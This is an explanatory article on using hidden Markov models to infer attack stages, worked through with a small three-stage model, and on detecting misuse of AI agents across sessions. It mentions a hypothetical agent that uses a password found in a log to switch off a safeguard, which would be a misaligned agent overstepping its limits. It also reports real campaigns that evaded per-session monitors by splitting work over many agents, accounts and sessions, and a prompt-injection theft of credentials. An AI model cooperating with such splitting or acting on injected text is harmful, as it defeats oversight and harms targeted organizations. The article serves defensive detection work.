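# Hidden Markov models for tracking multi-stage attacks, and their use for detecting misuse of AI agents across sessions

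## What would a stage tracker have to catch?

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a process whose states can't be observed directly but produce signals that can. In computer security, the process is an attack, the hidden states are its stages, such as early scouting or data theft, and the signals are warnings from monitoring software. Researchers have applied HMMs to network warnings since the early 2000s. In 2026, they proposed applying them to AI agents, which can carry out much of an attack themselves and spread the work over many separate conversations. In both cases, a sequence of weak signals may reveal an attack that no single signal would.

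### Intrusion detection and its alerts

*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a 2007 bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, defines intrusion detection as watching the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An incident is a breach of security policy, or an imminent threat of one. Outsiders who break in and employees who misuse legitimate privileges cause incidents, but so does a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine, because the definition doesn't require malice.

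An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that automates this monitoring and raises alerts about suspicious events. Its location determines what it can record. A network-based IDS usually sits at a network boundary, such as near a firewall, and inspects passing traffic. A host-based IDS runs on one machine and records running processes, system logs and file changes. NIST advised most organizations to use both, since each detects events that the other misses. The bulletin condenses a longer manual, Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which still has no final successor. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it, saying the comments it had collected no longer fit current technologies or threats.

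A single alert might record only a scan of a range of addresses or a login at an odd hour. Serious attacks usually involve many such events and are called multi-stage or multi-step attacks. *MAAC* (2020) starts from the observation that alerts cannot describe the overall attack, so software has to correlate them to reconstruct what happened. Rules written in advance can do this, but only for known attacks. Software can also cluster similar alerts and then connect the clusters. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) argues that this approach inherits the weakness of clustering against long-running, stealthy attacks. An intruder who sets off one alert a week may never produce a cluster.

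### The kill chain

To say how far an attack has got, one needs a list of stages. The best-known list comes from three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it means a process that fails if any one link fails, and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

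1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by way of a flaw in an application or operating system.
5. Installation: the attacker plants a back door in order to stay inside.
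6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server and takes instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, most often copying data out.

Hutchins and colleagues wrote for people defending against well-resourced groups that attack repeatedly over years. They observed that a detected intrusion usually shows the defender only one stage, but that the defender can infer some of the others from the order of the stages. If an IDS detects a machine taking instructions from an attacker's server, then delivery, exploitation and installation have already succeeded, even if no sensor recorded them. An HMM makes the same inference probabilistically.

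The same logic extends from one intrusion to a campaign, meaning all the events that serve one attacker's goal. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the attackers changed their packaging and delivery infrastructure, which got them past the earlier detections, but they reused the exploit, and by then the defenders had a countermeasure for it. The argument depends on attackers having to reuse tools and infrastructure because replacing everything each time costs too much.

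### Agents, sessions and accounts

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a task and picks an action, known as a tool call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a web request. Surrounding software executes the action and returns the result, and the model picks again. A session is one continuous run of this loop, with its own context, which is the text the model takes as input. When a session ends, the context is usually lost unless somebody saves notes and loads them into the next one.

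An account is the identity under which a provider serves and bills for the model. Accounts correspond poorly to campaigns, because one attacker can open twenty accounts. An account can also belong to an honest company whose access key someone has stolen, so the misuse is mixed in with months of legitimate work.

Most safety monitors evaluate one context at a time, though some newer ones read many accounts at once. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a coordinating model splits a hacking task into pieces and gives each piece to a fresh agent, presented as routine engineering. They tested a language model monitor that scored each context separately. It caught this attack only about a fifth of the time, but caught nearly every attack that ran its steps inside one context.

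### Three ways an agent comes to do harm

Most published cases are directed misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an agent for an attack. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an agent framework to search GitHub for application credentials. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organizations.

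In hijacking, the agent serves an honest user, but an outsider plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or document, and the model mistakes the text for an instruction. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes such an attack by a Russian-speaking criminal. The attacker fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The attacker promptly switched to the stolen keys for further intrusions. Within about four days, the same infrastructure had been used to attack roughly thirty AI companies with similar techniques. So hijacking and directed misuse can be two steps of one campaign, with different agents doing the harm in each.

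Finally, an agent may cause unrequested harm by taking a damaging action that neither its user nor any outsider asked for. For example, an agent told to repair a failing program might find an administrator's password in a log and use it to switch off the safeguard that was blocking the repair. NIST's definition of an incident covers this case because it does not require malice. The kill chain fits much less well, since nobody chose a target or prepared a weapon, and the agent may go directly from ordinary work to the damaging step, with no intermediate stages for a tracker to follow.

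Different parties hold the evidence in each case.

| | Model provider | Company running the agent | Defenders of the affected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed misuse | The attacker's requests and the agent's tool calls, often split over accounts | Often the attackers themselves, or a firm whose stolen key they are using | Scans, logins and data transfers, without the prompts behind them |
| Hijacking | An honest user's session that changes course after the agent reads outside text | The user's request, the outside text and the tool calls | Often the same company: its own logs and IDS alerts |
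| Unrequested harm | A harmless request followed by harmful tool calls | The request, the permissions it granted and the tool calls | Activity from an authorized agent, or from an outside one of unknown purpose |

The provider has the widest view, because it can compare customers with one another, but that view is incomplete. In one of the biological cases in Anthropic's September report, a platform hid its content behind a "zero data retention" service, which keeps no record of the exchanges, and sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. In another case, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. Network defenders see the effects on their own machines and have to guess the cause, but they may have evidence to guide them. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of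 Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked intrusions in which agents used standard tools and still left distinct traces.

### Two campaigns that no single session showed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run through its coding agent, Claude Code, by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The attackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate Claude agents as routine work. They also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences.

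In its shorter account of the same campaign, Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. These included the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the final choice of what to steal. The campaign therefore had stages, much like a kill chain, and the attackers' software tracked them. It recorded the state of each attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions, so that work could resume days later where it had stopped.

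Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic's own report is vaguer. In it, the company says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, and that it then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' account, but Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or accounts or explain how investigators linked them. The report does support the narrower point that the attackers were detected because they persisted, which is visible only across a sequence of requests.

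The September 2026 report describes a clearer case of splitting. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts registered under 16 organizations, each with a single operator, to build surveillance software and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the project into harmless-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A monitor that judged each session separately would have evaluated a series of small programming tasks.

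This actor used Claude to engineer and test tools and did not run live operations through it. Nearly everything the provider could observe was weaponization, the second stage of the kill chain, which the victim's defenders usually learn about only from the tools it produces. A tracker built on network stages would have stayed at stage two for the whole campaign. Stage lists designed for networks may need to be redrawn for providers, who see an attack earlier than defenders do but often lose sight of it before the intrusion ends.

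The report also describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who saved target lists, stolen credentials and the state of each operation between sessions, so more than one attacker has carried a campaign across sessions. Another case weakens the economic argument of Hutchins and colleagues. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. If attackers can replace their tools with little effort, recognizing old tools becomes a less useful defense. The order of an attack looks harder to change, since an intruder still has to get in before taking anything out, and this is perhaps the best reason to track stages.

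*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, 177 of them in 2026. The AI only assisted a person in 197 of the attacks, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may come from people looking harder. Providers also act on far more cases than they write up. For example, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

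The spies in the 2025 case used software that recorded how far each intrusion had progressed. A defender needs the same record but has to infer it from alerts or tool calls, which mostly look like ordinary work, arrive under several identities and are mixed with other users' traffic. The defender may also have little time, since some of the breaches in the 2026 report took two or three hours from start to finish. Can a running estimate of the attack's stage reveal an attack that no single event shows?

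## How does a hidden Markov model infer the stage of an attack?

An HMM keeps a running estimate of an attack's stage by combining the latest signal with all the earlier ones. It holds a probability for each stage and updates all of them whenever a signal arrives. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton developed the method in the 1960s, long before anyone applied it to intrusion alerts.

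### The parts of the model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, an appendix to their textbook on language processing, build the model from a list of hidden states, a list of possible observations and three sets of probabilities. In attack tracking, the hidden states often include one for ordinary activity besides the attack stages, and an observation is whatever the defender sees at one step, such as an alert or a tool call. The probabilities are:

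- A, the transition probabilities. The entry aᵢⱼ is the chance that an attack now in stage i will be in stage j at the next step.
- B, the emission probabilities. The entry bⱼ(o) is the chance that stage j produces observation o.
- π, the initial distribution. The entry πᵢ is the chance that the sequence starts in stage i.

The usual shorthand for the whole model is λ = (A, B, π).

Published models differ in what their hidden states and observations represent. *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues, 2018) builds one model, called an attack template, for each known attack, with one state per stage. *Intrusion Alert Prediction Using a Hidden Markov Model* (Thanthrige, Samarabandu and Wang, 2016) uses clusters of similar IDS alerts as observations and assigns no meaning to the hidden states, because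 its only aim is to predict the next alert. In *Attack Prediction using Hidden Markov Model* (Dass, Datta and Namin, 2021), the 13 observations are things a victim might notice on their phone, such as a sign-in page appearing, and the 11 hidden states are what the malicious app is doing at the time. For AI agents, *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes six stages and describes each tool call by a list of 20 numbers.

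All of these models rest on the same two independence assumptions. Write qₜ for the stage at step t and oₜ for the observation at step t. The Markov assumption is

P(qₜ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁) = P(qₜ | qₜ₋₁)

In words, the next stage depends only on the present one. How long the attacker has already spent there makes no difference, and neither does the route taken to get there (real attackers may well break this rule). The second assumption, output independence, is

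P(oₜ | all stages, all other observations) = P(oₜ | qₜ)

so an observation depends only on the stage that produced it. Two probes in a row therefore count as two separate pieces of evidence, even if one automated scan caused both. This is a doubtful assumption when a single language model produces every signal.

Dass and colleagues also state that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the sequence, a condition called time invariance that other descriptions often leave implicit. Under this condition, an attacker who is scouting is as likely to move to break-in at the fiftieth step as at the second.

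If these assumptions hold, the defender needs to store only the belief, which is the current probability of each stage given everything observed so far. The belief contains all the information from past observations that helps predict how the attack will continue.

### A model with three stages

The following model is small enough to work through by hand. It has three states: ordinary use (N), reconnaissance (R) and exploitation (E). It also has three kinds of signal. A quiet signal is an unremarkable event, a probe-like signal might be a request to list every available tool, and a credential-like signal might be an attempt to read a password file. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

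| Stage | Start | Next: N | Next: R | Next: E | Quiet | Probe-like | Credential-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, ordinary use | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| R, reconnaissance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| E, exploitation | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each stage has one row. The "Start" column is π, the three "Next" columns are A, and the last three columns are B. A single signal is not enough to identify the stage, because ordinary users send probe-like signals 5 percent of the time and an attacker in the middle of an exploitation looks quiet 40 percent of the time.

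The zero transition probabilities rule out a direct step from ordinary use to exploitation, or from exploitation back to reconnaissance. No later evidence can make the model infer one of these steps, whereas strong evidence can outweigh a probability that is low but not zero. In this model, an attacker who has begun exploitation can return to reconnaissance only through ordinary use.

### Updating the belief

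The forward algorithm produces the current belief. For each stage j it computes αₜ(j), the joint probability of the signals up to step t and of being in stage j at that step:

α₁(j) = πⱼ bⱼ(o₁)

αₜ(j) = Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ bⱼ(oₜ)

Dividing each α by the sum of the α's at the same step gives the belief, P(qₜ = j | o₁, …, oₜ). If we divide at every step and compute the next step from the belief, the result is the same and the arithmetic is easier to follow.

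Suppose the signals are probe, quiet, probe, credential. At the first probe, multiply the starting probabilities by the chance of a probe in each stage:

N: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

R: 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045

E: 0 × 0.20 = 0

These add up to 0.0540, and dividing each by the sum gives a belief of 0.917 for N and 0.083 for R. A probe is nine times as likely in reconnaissance as in ordinary use, but ordinary use started out 99 times as likely as reconnaissance, so it is still the more likely state.

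Before the second signal, the attack may have moved on. The transition probabilities turn the old belief into a forecast:

N: 0.9167 × 0.98 + 0.0833 × 0.05 = 0.9025

R: 0.9167 × 0.02 + 0.0833 × 0.85 = 0.0892

E: 0.0833 × 0.10 = 0.0083

The second signal is quiet, so multiply the forecasts by 0.94, 0.50 and 0.40 and rescale again. Ordinary use rises to 0.947. The remaining two signals work the same way, and the table shows every intermediate figure, in the order N, R, E. (Small discrepancies in the last digit come from rounding.)

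| Signal | Forecast | Forecast × emission | Sum | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9900, 0.0100, 0 | 0.0495, 0.0045, 0 | 0.0540 | 0.917, 0.083, 0 |
| Quiet | 0.9025, 0.0892, 0.0083 | 0.8484, 0.0446, 0.0033 | 0.8963 | 0.947, 0.050, 0.004 |
| Probe | 0.9303, 0.0612, 0.0085 | 0.0465, 0.0275, 0.0017 | 0.0758 | 0.614, 0.364, 0.022 |
| Credential | 0.6210, 0.3213, 0.0577 | 0.0062, 0.0161, 0.0231 | 0.0454 | 0.137, 0.354, 0.509 |

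The last row's forecast for exploitation adds the probability that the attacker has just moved on from reconnaissance (0.364 × 0.10 = 0.0364) to the probability that the attacker was already exploiting (0.022 × 0.95 = 0.0213), which gives 0.0577. A credential-like signal is 40 times as likely in exploitation as in ordinary use, so observing one raises the probability of exploitation from about 6 percent to just over half.

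The probability of reconnaissance is 0.083 after the first probe and 0.364 after the second, even though a quiet signal came in between. The second probe has a larger effect because it multiplies the small probability left over from the first.

The forward algorithm also takes little computation. Listing every possible sequence of stages and adding up their probabilities would give the same answer, but three stages and four signals already produce 81 sequences, and a hundred signals produce about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the forward algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to the number of signals times the square of the number of stages, which is about 900 for a hundred signals and three stages.

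### Does the template fit at all?

The belief always adds up to one, so it always points to some stage in the model, however badly the model suits the data. Narayan and colleagues include no state for ordinary use among their six, which means that every call in an honest session has to land in some attack stage, perhaps the one they name "trust building". A defender therefore needs a second number, the likelihood of the whole sequence under the model, P(O | λ). It is the sum of the final α's, or equivalently the product of the sums in the table above:

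0.05400 × 0.89627 × 0.07576 × 0.04535 = 1.66 × 10⁻⁴

That figure is useful mainly for comparison with another model's. Under a model in which ordinary use is the only state, the same four signals have probability 0.05 × 0.94 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.35 × 10⁻⁵. The sequence is about seven times as likely under the three-stage model. With several attack templates, comparing the sequence's probability under each one suggests which kind of attack is under way.

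In Shawly and colleagues' system, each template first computes P(O | λ), the likelihood of a window of alerts, and decodes the stages only if the result reaches a threshold. They allow thresholds between 0 and 0.5 but set theirs to zero, which every sequence reaches, so the threshold excluded nothing in their experiments. A fixed positive threshold would be hard to choose because each additional signal multiplies the likelihood by another factor and makes it smaller. Four signals bring it below 0.0002 here, and their windows ran to 500 alerts.

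Length causes a similar problem in their more elaborate design, which sorts the alerts into substreams by network address and then assigns each template the substream with the highest likelihood. Shorter substreams have an advantage unrelated to the attack unless all the substreams are equally long or the likelihoods are corrected for length. Comparing several models on the same sequence avoids this problem.

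### The likeliest path

An investigator may want the whole history: when did scouting start, and when did it turn into a break-in? The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of stages. It works like the forward algorithm, except that it keeps the largest term where the forward algorithm adds all of them:

v₁(j) = πⱼ bⱼ(o₁)

vₜ(j) = maxᵢ vₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ bⱼ(oₜ)

For each cell, the algorithm also records which previous stage gave the maximum. After the last signal, it picks the stage with the highest v and follows these records back to the start.

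Take reconnaissance at the third signal. Arriving from N gives 0.0456 × 0.02 = 0.00091, and arriving from R gives 0.00191 × 0.85 = 0.00163. The algorithm keeps the larger value and multiplies it by the chance of a probe, 0.45, which gives 0.00073. The full table is:

| Signal | N | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0495 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.0456, from N | 0.00191, from R | 0.00018, from R |
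| Probe | 0.00223, from N | 0.00073, from R | 0.00004, from R |
| Credential | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, from N | 3.11 × 10⁻⁵, from R | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵, from R |

Reconnaissance (R) has the highest final value, and the records lead back through R at every step. The most likely path is therefore R, R, R, R, although the forward algorithm found exploitation (E) to be the most likely current stage, at 0.509. The second most likely path, R, R, R, E, differs only in the last step, where staying in reconnaissance and producing a credential-like signal has probability 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, and moving to exploitation and producing one has probability 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0400.

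Both answers are correct, because they answer different questions. The forward algorithm adds up all the paths that end in a given stage. If the attacker is now exploiting, the exploitation may have begun at the second, third or fourth signal, and the reconnaissance before it may have begun at any of several points too. Each combination is a separate path:

| Paths ending in E | Probability × 10⁵ | Paths ending in R | Probability × 10⁵ |
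|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, R, E | 2.93 | R, R, R, R | 3.11 |
| N, N, R, E | 1.64 | N, N, R, R | 1.74 |
| R, R, E, E | 1.45 | N, R, R, R | 0.80 |
| R, E, E, E | 1.30 | N, N, N, R | 0.22 |
| N, R, R, E | 0.76 | All others | 0.01 |
| N, R, E, E | 0.38 | | |
| R, N, R, E | 0.01 | | |
| Total | 8.46 | Total | 5.89 |

No single path ending in exploitation is more probable than R, R, R, R, but together those paths are more probable than all the paths ending in reconnaissance. The most probable path has only 19 percent of the total probability. Lember and Koloydenko (2010) discuss this weakness in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*. They point out that engineers long treated the two methods as interchangeable, partly because many early applications had only two hidden states, which gives the methods little room to differ. On real biological data with six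 states, they found that the methods' error rates could differ by more than 13 percent. Attack-stage trackers tend to have five or more states, so the choice of method is likely to matter for them too.

There is also a way to estimate each stage with hindsight. *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* (2023) distinguishes filtering, which estimates the state at a given step from the data up to that step, from smoothing, which uses the data that came afterwards as well. The forward algorithm filters. Smoothing needs an additional backward pass, which computes βₜ(j), the probability of all later signals given stage j at step t. The smoothed probability is then

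γₜ(j) = αₜ(j) βₜ(j) / P(O | λ)

In the example, the probability of reconnaissance at the first signal was 0.083 based on that signal alone. Smoothing over all four signals raises it to 0.533. Choosing the most likely smoothed stage at each step gives R, R, R, E, which is the second most likely path overall.

A log of the most likely stage at each signal, estimated live, would be different again: N, N, N, E. The model forbids a jump from N to E, so the live estimates can't be read as a timeline. Smoothed estimates can also produce impossible sequences, though they don't here. The Viterbi path is never impossible, because it is the most probable path and an impossible path has probability zero.

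The method should depend on what the defender has to decide. A defender deciding whether to block the next tool call needs the current belief, while Viterbi is the natural choice for reconstructing a consistent sequence of events. Dass and colleagues use Viterbi to identify which of several related attacks is under way. Each attack in their model follows its own route through the states, so they can identify it from the path Viterbi finds.

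Papers on network attacks sometimes blur this distinction. Shawly and colleagues attribute their stage estimates to the Viterbi algorithm, but their detection procedure computes γₜ, the smoothed probability. Their software collects alerts into windows and processes each window as a whole, so the estimate for the first alert in a window of 500 also uses the other 499. A defender watching live would have to decide with much less evidence, and the gap between 0.083 and 0.533 gives some idea of how much that can matter.

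Using only the Viterbi path also affects predictions. Thanthrige and colleagues compute the probability of each possible next alert from the last stage on the path alone, which is R in the example. This gives a credential-like signal a probability of 0.083 at the next step. Averaging the predictions from every stage, weighted by the belief, gives 0.224, more than twice as high, because the belief includes the chance that exploitation has already begun.

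### Where the probabilities come from

So far the numbers in A, B and π have been given. If past attacks are labelled by stage, one can estimate these numbers by counting. For example, the estimated probability of moving from reconnaissance to exploitation is the number of times that move occurred, divided by the number of reconnaissance steps that were followed by another step. Shawly and colleagues trained their templates offline in a similar way, fitting each state to the alerts from its stage.

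Estimating probabilities by counting works poorly for rare events. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the method with a diary that records the weather, hot or cold, and the number of ice creams eaten on each of nine days. The diarist never ate only one ice cream on a hot day, so counting gives that combination a probability of zero. An attack template trained on a few incidents will also contain such zeros, and a single alert that was absent from the training data can then rule out the correct stage. A common remedy is to replace the zeros with small positive values.

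The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of stages. The three-stage model has 14 probabilities to estimate, not counting those fixed by the requirement that each row sum to one. A model with 11 states and 13 observations, the size Dass and colleagues use, has 252.

Labelled attacks are scarce, and the usual alternative is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which learns from observations alone. It starts from a guess at the probabilities and repeats two steps. In the first, it runs the forward and backward passes under the current guess and works out how often each transition and each emission probably occurred. In the second, it treats these expected counts as if they were real ones:

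new aᵢⱼ = expected moves from i to j ÷ expected steps in i that have a successor

new bⱼ(o) = expected steps in j with observation o ÷ expected steps in j

Training stops when the estimates stop changing noticeably between rounds. In one round on the four signals, the starting values give an expected 0.51 moves from R to E and an expected 1.77 steps in R before the last signal. The new probability of moving from R to E is 0.51 ÷ 1.77, or 0.29, up from 0.10. Just four signals nearly tripled the estimate, which is a good reason to train on many sequences.

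Each iteration of the Baum-Welch algorithm either raises the likelihood of the training data or leaves it unchanged. *Hidden Markov Models with Momentum* (2022) describes the algorithm as a hill climb that ends at a local maximum, so practitioners often run it many times from random starting points and keep the best result. It frequently works well anyway, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (2015) notes, but the result depends heavily on the starting guess. Any transition probability that starts at zero stays at zero, because the transition's expected count is always zero. Designers can therefore fix the allowed order of the stages by setting the forbidden transitions to zero, then let the algorithm estimate the remaining values.

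A more serious problem for stage tracking is that a model can fit the data well without learning meaningful states. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, studied HMMs trained this way to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The trained models spread the words roughly evenly over the hidden states, although real parts of speech are very unevenly distributed. Attack stages are far more uneven. If a three-state model is trained on raw logs of almost entirely innocent activity, it might well use all three states to distinguish kinds of ordinary work and have none left for exploitation. This wouldn't matter for Thanthrige and colleagues, who only predict alerts, but a defender who wants to know the stage needs labels, or at least a starting guess that gives each state its intended meaning.

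No one has yet estimated the transition probabilities for AI agents. Narayan and colleagues specify only that forward moves are more likely than backward ones, that jumps of more than two stages are unlikely, and that backward moves keep a small probability because attackers sometimes repeat themselves. They leave the values to later Baum-Welch training on labelled traces, and report that no existing benchmark supplies such traces. If labelled traces were available, one could estimate the probabilities by counting transitions, without Baum-Welch.

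### What a session boundary does to the belief

So far, the four signals have formed one continuous sequence. Now suppose the attacker closes the session after the third signal and sends the fourth, credential-like signal from a new session.

Azarafrooz (2026) argues in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that the safeguards around AI agents "reset to zero every session", which leaves them vulnerable to attacks split across sessions. In his example, one session lists files, another reads a configuration file, a third summarizes the credentials in it and a fourth sends the "report" to an outside address, and each request passes as ordinary work.

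If the monitor resets the belief at the boundary, it evaluates the credential-like signal against the starting distribution:

N: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

R: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

E: 0 × 0.40 = 0

The probability of ordinary use is then 0.0099 ÷ 0.0104, or 0.95. If the monitor instead carries the old belief over and treats the new session as the next step, the probability is 0.14, as before. The signal and the model are the same in both cases. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the probability of ordinary use falls below one half would raise it only in the second case, which is the basic reason for keeping memory across sessions.

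The starting distribution rules out exploitation, but this explains little of the gap caused by the reset. If exploitation instead starts with a probability of 0.001, taken from ordinary use, the inferred probability of ordinary use is still 0.92.

A reset matters less when the new session is long. If the attacker sends a second and a third credential-like signal in the same session, the probability that the reset tracker assigns to ordinary use drops from 0.95 to 0.66 and then to 0.09. It takes three signals to reach the level that the tracker with memory reached after one. But if the attacker sends only one such signal per session, the probability stays at 0.95 in every session, however many sessions there are.

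Most of the published designs don't carry evidence from one session or window to the next. Narayan and colleagues look for suspicious progressions in a sliding window of ten tool calls within one session. They chose ten because documented attacks span four to seven calls, and ten may be enough for an attack that stays in one session. Shawly and colleagues divide their alerts into windows that don't overlap, and their procedure includes no step that passes the belief from one window to the next. Yet they found no significant difference in stage detection between windows of 10 alerts and windows of 500, which suggests that starting over in each window did little harm on their data.

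This is probably because they reduced the alerts to 12 symbols and gave each a severity level based on its relation to the stages of the attack, so a single alert often came close to identifying the stage. Memory of earlier observations adds little when the signals are that strong, but it helps much more when each signal is weak, as in the Iranian campaign that Anthropic described, where the later sessions looked like small web-development jobs.

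Carrying the belief over takes almost no storage, since the three-stage model needs only three numbers per user. The discarded messages can't improve the estimate if the two independence assumptions hold, but otherwise they may contain evidence that the three numbers don't capture. Azarafrooz favours a monitor that keeps up to 50 of the most telling message fragments, which takes more storage but doesn't depend on those assumptions.

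The transition probabilities used here describe what happens from one signal to the next, so the monitor should keep its belief unchanged between sessions until another signal arrives, or fit a separate set of probabilities for gaps. If it kept applying the same probabilities during an idle week, the belief would drift towards 0.71 for ordinary use, 0.10 for reconnaissance and 0.19 for exploitation, whoever the user was, and an honest customer would come under suspicion after a holiday.

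Memory can also make an honest user look more like an attacker. In the same model, after a long record of only quiet signals, the belief in ordinary use settles at about 0.98. One credential-like signal then lowers it to 0.75, compared with 0.95 after a reset, because the carried belief includes the chance that an attack began unnoticed. The figure of 0.14 is right only if the same attacker sent all four signals. If a different customer had sent the two probes, the reset tracker's 0.95 would have been the better estimate.

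## How well have these models tracked attacks on networks?

HMMs have done well at recognizing attacks that resemble their training data, with published accuracies often above 90 percent. However, for most of the attacks in these tests, researchers either staged the attack on a test network or generated the alerts with a program. A model trained on one sequence of attack steps may do much worse against an intruder who follows a different one.

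### Early tests

*Detection and Classification of Network Intrusions using Hidden Markov Models* (Radosavac and Baras, 2003) modelled four attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Unix machine. All four send a program more data than it has reserved space for, so that the attacker's code runs. The observations were system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), grouped in blocks of 100. Each attack had five or six states, from starting the vulnerable program to opening a command shell.

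The reported rates of false alarms and missed attacks were very low, but the HMMs did little of the detecting. A fixed rule first flagged any block with an oversized argument or an unexpected shell. The HMMs then classified the block as one of the four attacks, assuming it had to be one of them. They also had little training data. Each attack supplied four to six blocks, and only one or two of those contained the attack itself.

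Ourston, Matzner and colleagues (2004) argued for using HMMs to detect attacks that unfold over a long time. An intruder usually has to scan a network before breaking in, but can choose among many ways of scanning it. An HMM can represent both the order of the stages, through its transition probabilities, and the possible actions within each stage, through its emission probabilities.

The team compared the HMM with decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple tests, and with the neural networks of the time. The HMM performed about 5 percent better than the decision trees and at least 30 percent better than the neural networks. Its lead over the decision trees grew as the attacks became more complex. Its advantage also grew when there were fewer training examples, which matters because serious attacks are rare. The team also reduced the labelling work by labelling fewer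 than 200 feature values instead of thousands of examples.

### The DARPA 2000 recordings

Several later studies rely on DARPA 2000, a set of recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made for the US defence research agency DARPA. In its best-known scenario, the attacker sweeps a network for live machines, probes them for a vulnerable administration service and breaks in through it. The attacker then installs flooding software and launches a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which several machines overwhelm a target with traffic. The recording is public, and its five phases are known and clearly ordered, so researchers can use it to train and score stage trackers.

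*Real-Time Multistep Attack Prediction Based on Hidden Markov Models* (Holgado, Villagra and Vazquez, 2020) used an HMM to predict the next step of a DDoS attack. According to the summary in *IT Intrusion Detection Using Statistical Learning and Testbed Measurements* (Wang and Stadler, 2024), the model covers three stages and was trained on the DARPA 2000 dataset. The model's observations are alerts from Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, reduced to 10 symbols.

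Holgado and colleagues turned alerts into symbols by clustering the entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and matching each alert to a cluster. They did this to avoid overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data. A model with three states and 10 symbols has 35 probabilities to estimate, compared with 305 if each of 100 alert types had its own symbol.

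The system also compares the number of alerts so far with the average number in training when it calculates the probability that the attack will succeed. An intruder who sets off fewer alerts than usual might therefore appear less far along. Holgado and colleagues tested the system on a virtual network with then-current vulnerabilities and concluded that it could predict steps in real time. Wang and Stadler add that its accuracy was much lower when training used no stage labels. Narayan and colleagues adapted the system's design for AI agents, so its results on networks are part of the evidence for their version.

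A single recording is a weak basis for estimating transition probabilities. Suppose one stage produces 100 alerts before the attacker moves on. Counting gives a 1 percent chance of moving on after each alert, but this estimate is based on only one observed transition. If more IDS rules had been enabled, the same attack would have produced more alerts in that stage, and the estimated probability would have been lower.

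The Lincoln Laboratory recordings also leave out tricks that real attackers use. Radosavac and Baras worked with the laboratory's earlier recordings, from 1998 and 1999, and note that no attacker in them disguised a command with wildcard characters, which can hide it from a monitor that looks for exact text. They also modelled a fifth attack but lacked the data to test it.

### The training problem

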